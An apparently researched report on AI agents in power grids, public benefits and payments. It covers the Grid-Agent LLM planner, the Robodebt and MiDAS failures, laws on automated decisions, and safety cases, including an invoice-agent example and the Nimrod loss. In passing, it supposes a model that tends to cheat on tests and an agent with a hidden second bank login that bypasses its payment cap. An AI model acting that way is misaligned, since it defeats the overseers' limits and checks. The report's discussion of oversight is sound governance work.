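1. The topology agent describes the network and lists what is wrong.
2. The planner, an LLM, proposes a series of actions. Its prompt tells it to try switching lines first, then using batteries, and to cut customers' demand last.
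3. The executor applies the actions to a copy of the network in a power-flow program.
4. The validator runs the calculation again to see whether the problems have gone and whether new ones have appeared.
5. The summariser explains the solution in plain language.

If a plan fails to help or makes things worse, the system rolls the copy of the network back to its earlier state and the planner tries again. This discards bad plans before anyone uses them, but it can't undo an action on a real grid. How reliably it catches bad plans depends on how well the copy matches the real network.

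Zhang and colleagues tried six LLMs from OpenAI and Google as the planner on standard test networks with 14 to 69 connection points and up to 29 problems at once. Four solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. The weakest model almost never cut customers' demand, which may explain some of its failures. The fastest model took under six seconds on average, and the two largest took more than 16.

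The perfect score is limited evidence that the planner would work in practice. There were only seven scenarios, and seven successes in seven independent trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 35%. The planner could also add batteries to the network, up to a set number. An operator with an overloaded line this evening can't do that, so some of the solutions may not be available in practice. The validator's list of problems also omits breaches of the N−1 rule, so a repaired network could pass even if the next line failure would overload it.

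The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates Grid-Agent's safeguards as "partial". It compares systems on whether they have an explicit check and fail safely. Several of the others have only an implicit check, and one has none.

Zhang and colleagues describe Grid-Agent as exploratory. They have not yet compared it with the optimisation software that engineers already use for these problems, so the tests can't show that an LLM does the job better. Newer LLMs would probably plan better than the 2025 models tested.

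The tools in today's control rooms have much less authority than either design. California's outage agents only prepare information for human reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes tools that give operators recommendations in real time.

| | Shamseldein's controller | Grid-Agent | California's outage agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
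| Task | Adjust 48 generators | Plan switching, battery use and cuts in demand | Review requests to take equipment out of service |
| Speed | About 10 milliseconds per proposal | About 6 to 16 seconds per repair | More than 500 requests in under eight minutes |
| Check on its output | Algebra, then a simulation | Power-flow calculation on a copy | Human reviewers |
| Evidence | Simulation | Simulation | Daily use, with no published error rates |

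Shamseldein's commands arrive ten times a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. But if Grid-Agent delivers a plan within 16 seconds and an operator has several minutes to relieve an overloaded line, the operator has time to read it. Speed is therefore a poor reason to let a system like Grid-Agent act without approval.

### More automation and more dependence

The two main arguments for more automation are speed, as in Shamseldein's case for faster frequency control, and volume, as in California's outage reviews. CIGRE's working group lists data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems AI could help with.

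The need for speed is a strong reason to use narrow controls that engineers can test thoroughly. It does little to justify giving an LLM agent control of switches, because LLMs are too slow for the tasks that people can't do in time. The volume of information is a reason to use assistants that sort and summarise it, which can leave the decision to an operator.

Shamseldein cites Britain's August 2019 blackout as a reason for faster automatic response. After a lightning strike, a gas plant and an offshore wind farm lost output at almost the same time, and the grid didn't have enough reserve to cover both losses. Automatic devices cut off more than a million customers within two minutes, which stopped the frequency falling further, and engineers restored supplies within an hour. But the wind farm had lost output because its automatic controls reacted badly to the disturbance, so the blackout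 is an equally strong reason to test automatic controls better.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried about dependence in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before AI is so deeply embedded that removing or fixing it becomes too expensive.

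New York officials share the concern. They have audited how the state's utilities use AI and warned of a risk in the utilities' "growing dependency" on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

An assistant can create this dependence without sending a command. Suppose outage agents cut daily review work from 40 hours to ten, and the utility keeps only enough analysts for ten hours of review. The analysts still have formal authority over every outage, but if the agents fail, the utility can review only a quarter of the day's work by hand.

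Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. Data centres have backup generators, but a long blackout can exhaust the generators' fuel or cut the data centres' links to a control room. An agent in the cloud could therefore become unavailable just when operators needed help to restart the grid, so they would need a restart plan that works without it.

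## How do governments limit agents that act for the state?

A customer who dislikes a bank's payment agent can change banks, but someone applying for a disability benefit has no other office to go to. Officials may do only what the law allows, and they usually have to give reasons and let people appeal. An agent that acts for the state therefore needs legal authority as well as evidence that it is safe.

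### Who has the power to decide

Laws usually give a power to a minister, an agency head or officials of a certain rank. Those people can often delegate it to other staff, which doesn't include software. *Automated decision making* (2026), a guide from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel for officials who commission new laws, requires express authority in legislation before an automated system can make an administrative decision.

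In the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a tax official used template software to produce a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle the debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a binding decision because no official had decided to waive the interest. If an agent sends such letters without legal authority, people may be unable to rely on them.

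Some legal tests also call for judgement, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts to find work. An official who applies the same fixed criteria to everyone, instead of considering each case on its merits, "fetters" this discretion. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Senate committees look for this problem in bills that authorise automated decisions. An LLM agent can consider more of a person's circumstances than a fixed program, so it might fetter discretion less, but it might also treat two identical claimants differently.

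An Australian bill would let computers make discretionary decisions in the national disability scheme, apparently for the first time, Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*.

An agent needs less authority to prepare a case than to decide it. The table follows a disability claim.

| Stage | What the agent does | What a mistake can do |
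| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather | Requests a missing medical record | Leaves out evidence that supports the claim |
| Draft | Summarises the file and recommends refusal | Misleads the caseworker who decides |
| Decide | Refuses the claim | Leaves the claimant without income |
| Enforce | Stops payments or takes a debt from wages | Removes money the claimant already depends on |

A caseworker with 80 files a day may have time to read only the summaries. In that case the drafting agent largely determines the outcomes, even though a person signs each letter.

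### Why governments automate, and what they have tried

Automation could reduce delays, inconsistent decisions and errors in public offices. In 2024, Americans who applied for disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision. The study *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another. In the 2024 financial year, overpayments and underpayments together came to about 10.9% of the food assistance that US states paid out, though applicants made some of those errors.

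An agent could check every claim against the same list and ask for a missing document on the day the claim arrives. But if it applied the wrong rule, it would make the same mistake in every case.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. The list doesn't separate agents from other AI.

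The projects that governments have described in more detail mostly keep AI away from final decisions. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, its main website. The assistant's announced task is to guide jobseekers to training and support, not to decide their claims. In the same month Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, so a human makes the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most. However, the contractors' pay depends partly on the spending they avert, which gives them an incentive to refuse requests.

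Published evaluations of AI agents in government are scarce. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 civil servants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. They mainly used it to draft and summarise, so the trial provides little evidence of how often an agent would wrongly refuse a claim.

### Robodebt

Better evidence about harm comes from two older systems that were not AI agents. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme nicknamed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A program compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency every two weeks. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the program divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

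Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program would average the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each. It would then calculate an overpayment for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the person owed nothing.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. The government refunded the money it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

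In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who had received a letter owed nothing. That figure understates the scheme's failure, because the law did not let the government base a debt on averaged income alone, even if the amount was correct.

Human review used to prevent many such errors. Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead.

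Appeals did not stop the use of averaging either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal by the government would have led to a published ruling from a higher level, but it didn't appeal. It changed the result for that person and kept using the method on everyone else. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

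### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to compare claims with employers' records. If the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had found work. If the claimant didn't reply, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud.

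Some of the mismatches came from the same mistake as Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked only part of it appeared to have hidden income.

The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

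| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff were still wrong almost half the time. They worked from the same records and flags as the software, so they had no independent information.

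Claimants accused of fraud had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took money from them, after the deadline had passed. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A 2017 law requires an employee to examine the facts and decide independently whether a claimant committed fraud, instead of relying only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

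### What carries over to agents

Both systems followed fixed rules, and a lawyer who read Robodebt's formula could have found the flaw in an afternoon. An agent's mistakes would probably be less uniform, and so harder to find and prove. But an agent could also write to the employer, collect the payslips and work out the true fortnightly income, which would avoid the central error in both schemes.

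The failures around the software can also happen with agents. Officials never settled whether the law allowed Robodebt's method. Both governments automated accusations without adding enough people to handle the replies, and MiDAS treated people who didn't reply as guilty. A more capable model would not fix any of these problems. An agent that sent 20,000 well-written letters a week could do the same damage, and people might find its letters more convincing.

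### The rules in force

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies are in M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. Britain and the EU rely mainly on data protection law, which covers companies as well as the state, and Australia mostly sets rules in individual Acts.

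| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | What they require | Who decides or may make exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Testing, an impact assessment and a named person who accepts the risk, all before use | The agency's chief AI officer may waive requirements |
| Canada | Systems that make or assist decisions about a client | A published impact assessment before use, and expert review from level II | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
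| Britain | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a chance to respond, contest it and get human review | A reviewer must be able to change the decision |
| EU | Much the same decisions as in Britain | Authorisation in law, a contract or explicit consent | The authorising law must include safeguards |
| Australia | Statutory decisions made by a computer | Express authority in legislation | Depends on the Act |

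The Canadian entries follow the version of the directive in force in April 2024. The government has since reviewed the directive and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so some details may have changed. In the 2024 version, the head of the department must approve a level III system, whose effects can be hard to reverse. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system, whose effects are irreversible.

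The US memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud or setting penalties. Unless an official rebuts this presumption in writing, the agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, offer timely human review and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

Whether the safeguards apply depends largely on how agencies interpret the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can strongly influence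 an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. The MiDAS figures support this objection, since 44% of the findings with some human involvement were wrong. OPM's test is stricter than "some involvement", but an agency that relies on it should measure how often its officials disagree with the AI.

Canada avoids the problem by covering systems that assist with decisions as well as those that make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only summarise a client's file for an officer, and a system remains under the directive even if a human makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, safeguards don't lower the impact level either. The directive would therefore cover the drafting agent in the disability example, while a US agency might conclude that the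 same agent was not high-impact.

The two countries also differ on older kinds of software. The US memo excludes systems that run entirely on rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems if they replace or assist judgement, but not simple calculations set out in law.

Exemptions for pilots are another gap, because a wrongly refused claimant loses the same income in a pilot as in a national programme. US agencies may run a pilot without the minimum safeguards if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. They should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. In Canada, a pilot must comply with the country's rules as soon as its output contributes to decisions about real people.

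Waivers can weaken the US rules further. The memo lets a chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office and normally publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Critics told Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the memo's reporting duties should still apply to high-impact systems.

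Britain relaxed its law on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition to a framework that permits such decisions with safeguards. Fully automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still face stricter conditions. Under the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), they need explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes substantial public interest. An agent that decides disability claims from medical records would have to meet these conditions.

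The British safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an agency could try to avoid them by having a clerk click "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, which could make the test easier or harder to meet.

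The EU still applies the older, stricter approach. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person nominally make the final decision may not be enough. According to the Digital Policy Alert summary *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position for changing data protection law, but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they must still negotiate it with the other EU institutions.

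Australia has the least complete framework, despite Robodebt. The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent law on automated decisions in 2023. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing one in July 2026. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September, which would make human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). From 10 December 2026, agencies under the Privacy Act must be open about automated decisions (MinterEllison, 2026). This will help people find out that a computer was involved, without limiting what it may decide.

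### Whether a right of appeal is enough

Supporters of automation often point out that people can appeal wrong decisions. In an appeal, a person can present facts that no database contains, and the agency has to explain its decision. Litigation also ended Robodebt. For a decision with small, reversible effects, such as one about a parking permit, an easy appeal may be enough protection.

For larger decisions, too few people appeal. If *e* is the number of wrong refusals, *a* the share of those people who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, the number of errors left is:

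*e* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 claims, 20% of those people appeal and 90% of them win. Appeals then correct 900 errors and leave 4,100. Even if every appeal succeeded, 4,000 errors would remain. People who are ill, struggle to read the refusal letter or fear losing their other benefits are probably less likely to appeal, so they may bear most of the remaining errors.

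Delay also harms people whose challenges succeed. If each of the 900 waits six months for a benefit of £400 a month, together they go without £2.16 million during that time. Back payment won't reverse an eviction that happens while they wait. The draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives organisations one month to respond to a challenge, or three months if it is complex.

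Automation can also produce appeals faster than anyone can hear them. Under Robodebt, cases rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If 5% of people had appealed at both rates, appeals would have risen from 1,000 a year to 1,000 a week. At that weekly rate, a tribunal able to hear 2,000 appeals a year would have a backlog of 50,000 after one year, which is 25 years of work. An agency can prevent this by capping the number of adverse decisions its agent makes each week at what reviewers can handle.

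The ICO advises agencies to treat frequent reversals on appeal as a sign that the system may be faulty. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that the system is working. MiDAS made tens of thousands of false accusations that people didn't see in time to appeal. To estimate the error rate, an agency has to re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody appealed. If independent reviewers found no errors in 300 randomly chosen refusals, the error rate for refusals would probably be below 1%.

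A useful appeal also needs records of what the agent read and did, but US record-keeping rules may not guarantee them. According to the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record, and agencies may destroy some intermediate records after producing the next version. A claimant who suspects that an agent overlooked a doctor's letter could then find that the agency kept only the final decision.

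When people are heard matters as much as their right to be heard. Michigan took people's wages first and heard their side later, if at all. An agency that lets an AI agent propose a debt can instead delay collection until the person has replied or a caseworker has contacted them, and can pause it during an appeal. Some people who owe money will use the delay to avoid paying, but the agency can usually still pursue them afterwards.

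## How is the case for an agent's safety made, and who checks it?

A company may have good test results, spending caps and a working stop control for its agent, but somebody still has to judge whether together they make the agent safe enough. Engineers in several industries set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Others can then check each step of the reasoning.

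### What a safety case contains

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor site. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators were moving from detailed rules to safety goals, leaving each operator to show how it would meet them. Offshore oil and railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. The approach could suit AI agents, because detailed rules about them would soon be out of date.

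A safety case starts with a top claim about the system and the conditions in which people will use it. The writer divides the claim into sub-claims, supports each with evidence and lists the assumptions behind it. In an example from *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The two sub-claims are that engineers have removed or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified, and that they developed the software to the right safety integrity level.

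The writer of a safety case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack. Without an argument in between, a reader can't tell whether the model failed its hacking tests because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools.

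### A safety case for an invoice agent

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay supplier invoices of up to $1,000 without approval. The company expects about 30 payments a day, averaging $400. The top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for this work. The company defines "acceptably safe" as losing less than $10,000 a year on average to ordinary mistakes and no more than $50,000 to any one fraud.

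Under the conditions of use, the agent pays only existing suppliers, runs on one named version of a model, and works only when a trained clerk is on duty. The company supports the top claim with five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company knows how the agent could pay the wrong party | A hazard analysis using STPA, with help from the clerks | The analysts thought of every important situation |
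| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments go wrong | No errors on 3,000 past invoices | Future invoices resemble past ones |
| The agent rarely pays forged invoices | It paid none of 300 forged test invoices | Real forgers use similar tricks |
| The agent can't pay out more than $20,000 a day | Tests of the cap in the payment software | The agent has no other way to move money |
| Staff can limit the damage if something goes wrong | A drill in which a clerk stopped all payments within two minutes | Somebody notices the problem |

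The argument about ordinary mistakes is fairly strong. The agent would make about 7,500 payments in a year of 250 working days. At one error per 1,000 payments, it would lose about $3,000 a year, well below the $10,000 limit.

The weakest step in the safety case is generalizing from 300 forged test invoices to real forgeries, because the test covers only the tricks the testers knew about.

The company therefore has to consider what happens if a forger succeeds. Normal payments use about $12,000 of the daily cap, so a forger could take $8,000 a day without reaching it. If nobody noticed for 20 working days, the company would lose $160,000, more than three times its limit. The drill tested how fast a clerk can stop the agent, but not how fast anyone would notice the fraud.

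The company could compare the agent's payments each week with statements that staff get directly from suppliers. The forger would then have about five working days and could take $40,000, which is within the limit. The company would no longer have to guess how clever forgers are, but it would have to make sure staff do the comparison every week.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the company is 95% sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). Such figures can look more precise than they are, since the 95% is usually somebody's opinion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to make a weak argument look rigorous.

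### Methods developed for AI

Researchers at the University of York have developed several of the best-known methods for AI safety cases. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers a single trained model, from the choice of training data to deployment. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system around the model, including how it behaves in conditions it wasn't designed for. The invoice agent, for example, might receive an invoice in a language the company never tested.

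Habli and colleagues describe how using AMLAS changed a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large dose changes can harm these patients. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers traced the hazard to the model's training, added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained it, which cut the figure to 8%. Anyone making a safety case for the new version would still have to explain why 8% is acceptable.

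York's 2025 BIG argument combines these methods with two further arguments. One addresses ethical questions, such as whether the people who bear the risk also get some of the benefit. The other addresses general-purpose models such as LLMs, whose developers don't know how customers will use them.

UL 4600 is a US standard, first published in 2020, for products that operate without human supervision, mainly driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and design questions for developers to consider, but doesn't set particular tests or pass marks. It also calls for developers to choose measurements that will show, once the product is in use, whether a claim in the safety case has stopped being true.

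Whatever the method, reviewers can look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. In the invoice case, reviewers might find that the agent has a second login to the bank, that the 3,000 past invoices had already been through a fraud filter, or that forgers have changed their methods since the test.

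*Defeater Cards* recommends recording why somebody raised each defeater, what assumptions it depends on and how serious it would be. If the company dismisses a defeater, it should record why, so that a later reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

LLMs can also suggest defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) analyses 171 defeaters that an LLM produced for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the equipment that protects CERN's particle collider. The two arguments had 317 and 506 elements, so a human reviewer could easily miss a gap. But if the LLM reviewing a safety case is the same model the agent is built on, it may miss the same problems as the agent.

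There seems to be no published safety case for an agent that makes payments, controls a grid or decides benefit claims. Habli and colleagues take their examples from medicine, aviation, robotics and satellites, and call for more case studies of real AI systems.

The closest example comes from government purchasing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, applied their own template to a pilot in which the LLM GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score suppliers' bids. It only scored documents, so it was not an agent in the full sense. Because no bid has a definitively correct score, they did not try to show that the scores were right. They claimed instead that one person working with the AI was at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people, and defined the added risk as:

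risk with the AI and one person − risk with two people

This comparison is practical, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose two people make a serious mistake on 2% of bids, and the agency will accept a rate at most one percentage point higher. Even if both processes had a 2% error rate in a trial, the agency would need about 1,060 bids scored by each process to be 95% confident that the new one was within that margin. Somebody would also have to decide which scores were mistakes, and the comparison is reassuring only if the two people were doing the job well.

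### Nimrod and "paper safety"

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to confirm a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case that the manufacturer of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, produced in 2004 and 2005. It described the aircraft as safe. On 2 September 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

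Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that 40% of the risks in the safety case had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

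Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". People wrote these safety cases to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance.

A company could easily repeat these mistakes with an agent, especially if it has already paid for the software and promised savings to its shareholders. LLMs can also produce a long, plausible safety case in minutes, which makes length and polish even weaker signs of careful work.

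Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, from the first design until the system is retired. They think AI developers have invited the criticism by writing safety cases mostly at the end of development. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

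Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is also thin. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, accept that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible rather than because research has shown that they work. Haddon-Cave still considers them "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the risks rather than assume safety.

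### How to keep a safety case accurate

One safeguard is to have somebody with no stake in the result look for flaws in the argument. Independence alone doesn't ensure that a reviewer will do this. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A reviewer also needs enough time, access to the people who do the work, and the power to delay approval. A company could test its reviewers by removing a piece of evidence from a draft and seeing whether they notice.

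Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to have a major role in writing safety cases, because they know how people use the equipment in practice. For the invoice agent, the clerks could list what goes wrong with invoices, such as a supplier often sending the same one twice. An outsider, who has less reason to defend the project, could then challenge the argument.

The operator also has to monitor its assumptions, since a sound argument can become wrong without anyone editing it. The invoice case might include checks like these:

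| Assumption | What the company monitors | What it does if the assumption fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has not changed | The model version recorded with each payment | Holds payments until the new version passes the tests |
| Invoices resemble the test invoices | The share in new formats or languages | Sends the unfamiliar ones to a clerk |
| The agent has no other way to move money | Differences between bank statements and the payment software's records | Revokes the agent's credentials |
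| Staff compare payments with suppliers' statements | The date of the last comparison | Stops the agent if the comparison is more than a week late |

The last column matters most because, if staff only record that an assumption has failed, the agent will keep making payments that the safety case no longer supports.

Published failure reports let other organisations correct their own safety cases. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod safety case's shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, although the accident did not involve nuclear power. Banks can similarly use AISI's report on its July incident to check whether their test agents have internet access they don't need.

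Companies have reason to keep failures secret, because a report could help attackers or people who want to sue. Aviation reduces this problem with confidential reporting schemes that remove names before sharing the lessons. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases, which would let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes between versions. Regulators could also use it to find every agency relying on an assumption that had just failed elsewhere.

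### Who does the checking

A good checker is independent of the people who want the agent approved, has access to the system and its records, and understands both AI and the work the agent does. In practice, each kind of checker lacks at least one of these.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal review team | Low, because it has the same employer | Usually full access to staff, settings and logs | Knows the business but may know little about AI |
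| Outside auditor | Moderate, because the company chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely between firms |
| Sector regulator | High | Can often demand records by law | Knows the sector's hazards but may have few AI specialists |
| Government AI institute | High | Mainly tests models, often by agreement with developers | Knows how models fail but not how a particular bank or grid works |

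An internal team can see that the daily cap is set wrong, but its manager may want the project to go ahead. An outside auditor can be blunter, but may lose clients if it often refuses approval. AISI could find that a model tends to cheat, but it wouldn't normally know whether a company's payment software enforces its caps. A regulator usually has the most power to stop a system, but it can examine only a small share of the agents in use.

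These checkers work best together. An internal team could check every change to the invoice agent, an outside auditor could try to find flaws in the safety case once a year, and a regulator could inspect a sample of companies. Government agencies often have no sector regulator above them, so auditors, courts and data protection authorities have to do more of the checking.

### How responsibility divides

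An agent usually depends on at least three organisations, none of which can see the whole system: the developer that trained the model, the supplier that built the agent around it, and the operator that uses it.

| Organisation | What it controls | What it should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model's training and updates | How the model behaves in tests, and what changed in each version |
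| Supplier | The tools, prompts and software that enforce limits | That the agent can't bypass its limits |
| Operator | The agent's permissions, data, caps and staff | That the whole arrangement is safe for the stated use |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds cloud platforms and open-source projects to the list, and concludes that none of these groups can make agents safe alone. Problems are likely where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins. For example, the operator may assume the supplier tests each new model, while the supplier assumes the developer does.

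Lee and colleagues point out that a developer may update a model without the operator's knowledge. An operator can partly address this in its contract by requiring, for example, 60 days' notice of any change, access to the old version while it tests the new one, and prompt warning of failures at other customers. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, and would then have to rely more on limits that work with any model, such as a cap in its own payment software.

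Of the three, only the operator can write the safety case for a particular use, because only the operator knows what the agent may do there and what happens when it fails. The operator still needs evidence from the other two. If a supplier won't explain how it enforces a limit, the operator should treat that limit as unproven.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the most detailed law on AI in finance, energy grids and government. It sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including some in each sector.

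| Area | What counts as high-risk | What generally does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | AI that serves as a safety component in managing or operating the supply | Office tools with no safety role |
| Credit | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy, or setting their credit score | Detecting financial fraud |
| Public benefits | Assessing whether people qualify for essential benefits, or granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them | Narrow preparatory tasks, unless the AI profiles people |

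The invoice agent would probably fall outside these categories, even though it could lose a lot of money. The law concentrates on threats to people's health, safety and rights, so the lack of a high-risk label doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. These duties cover some of what a safety case contains, but the Act doesn't require providers to present a safety case.

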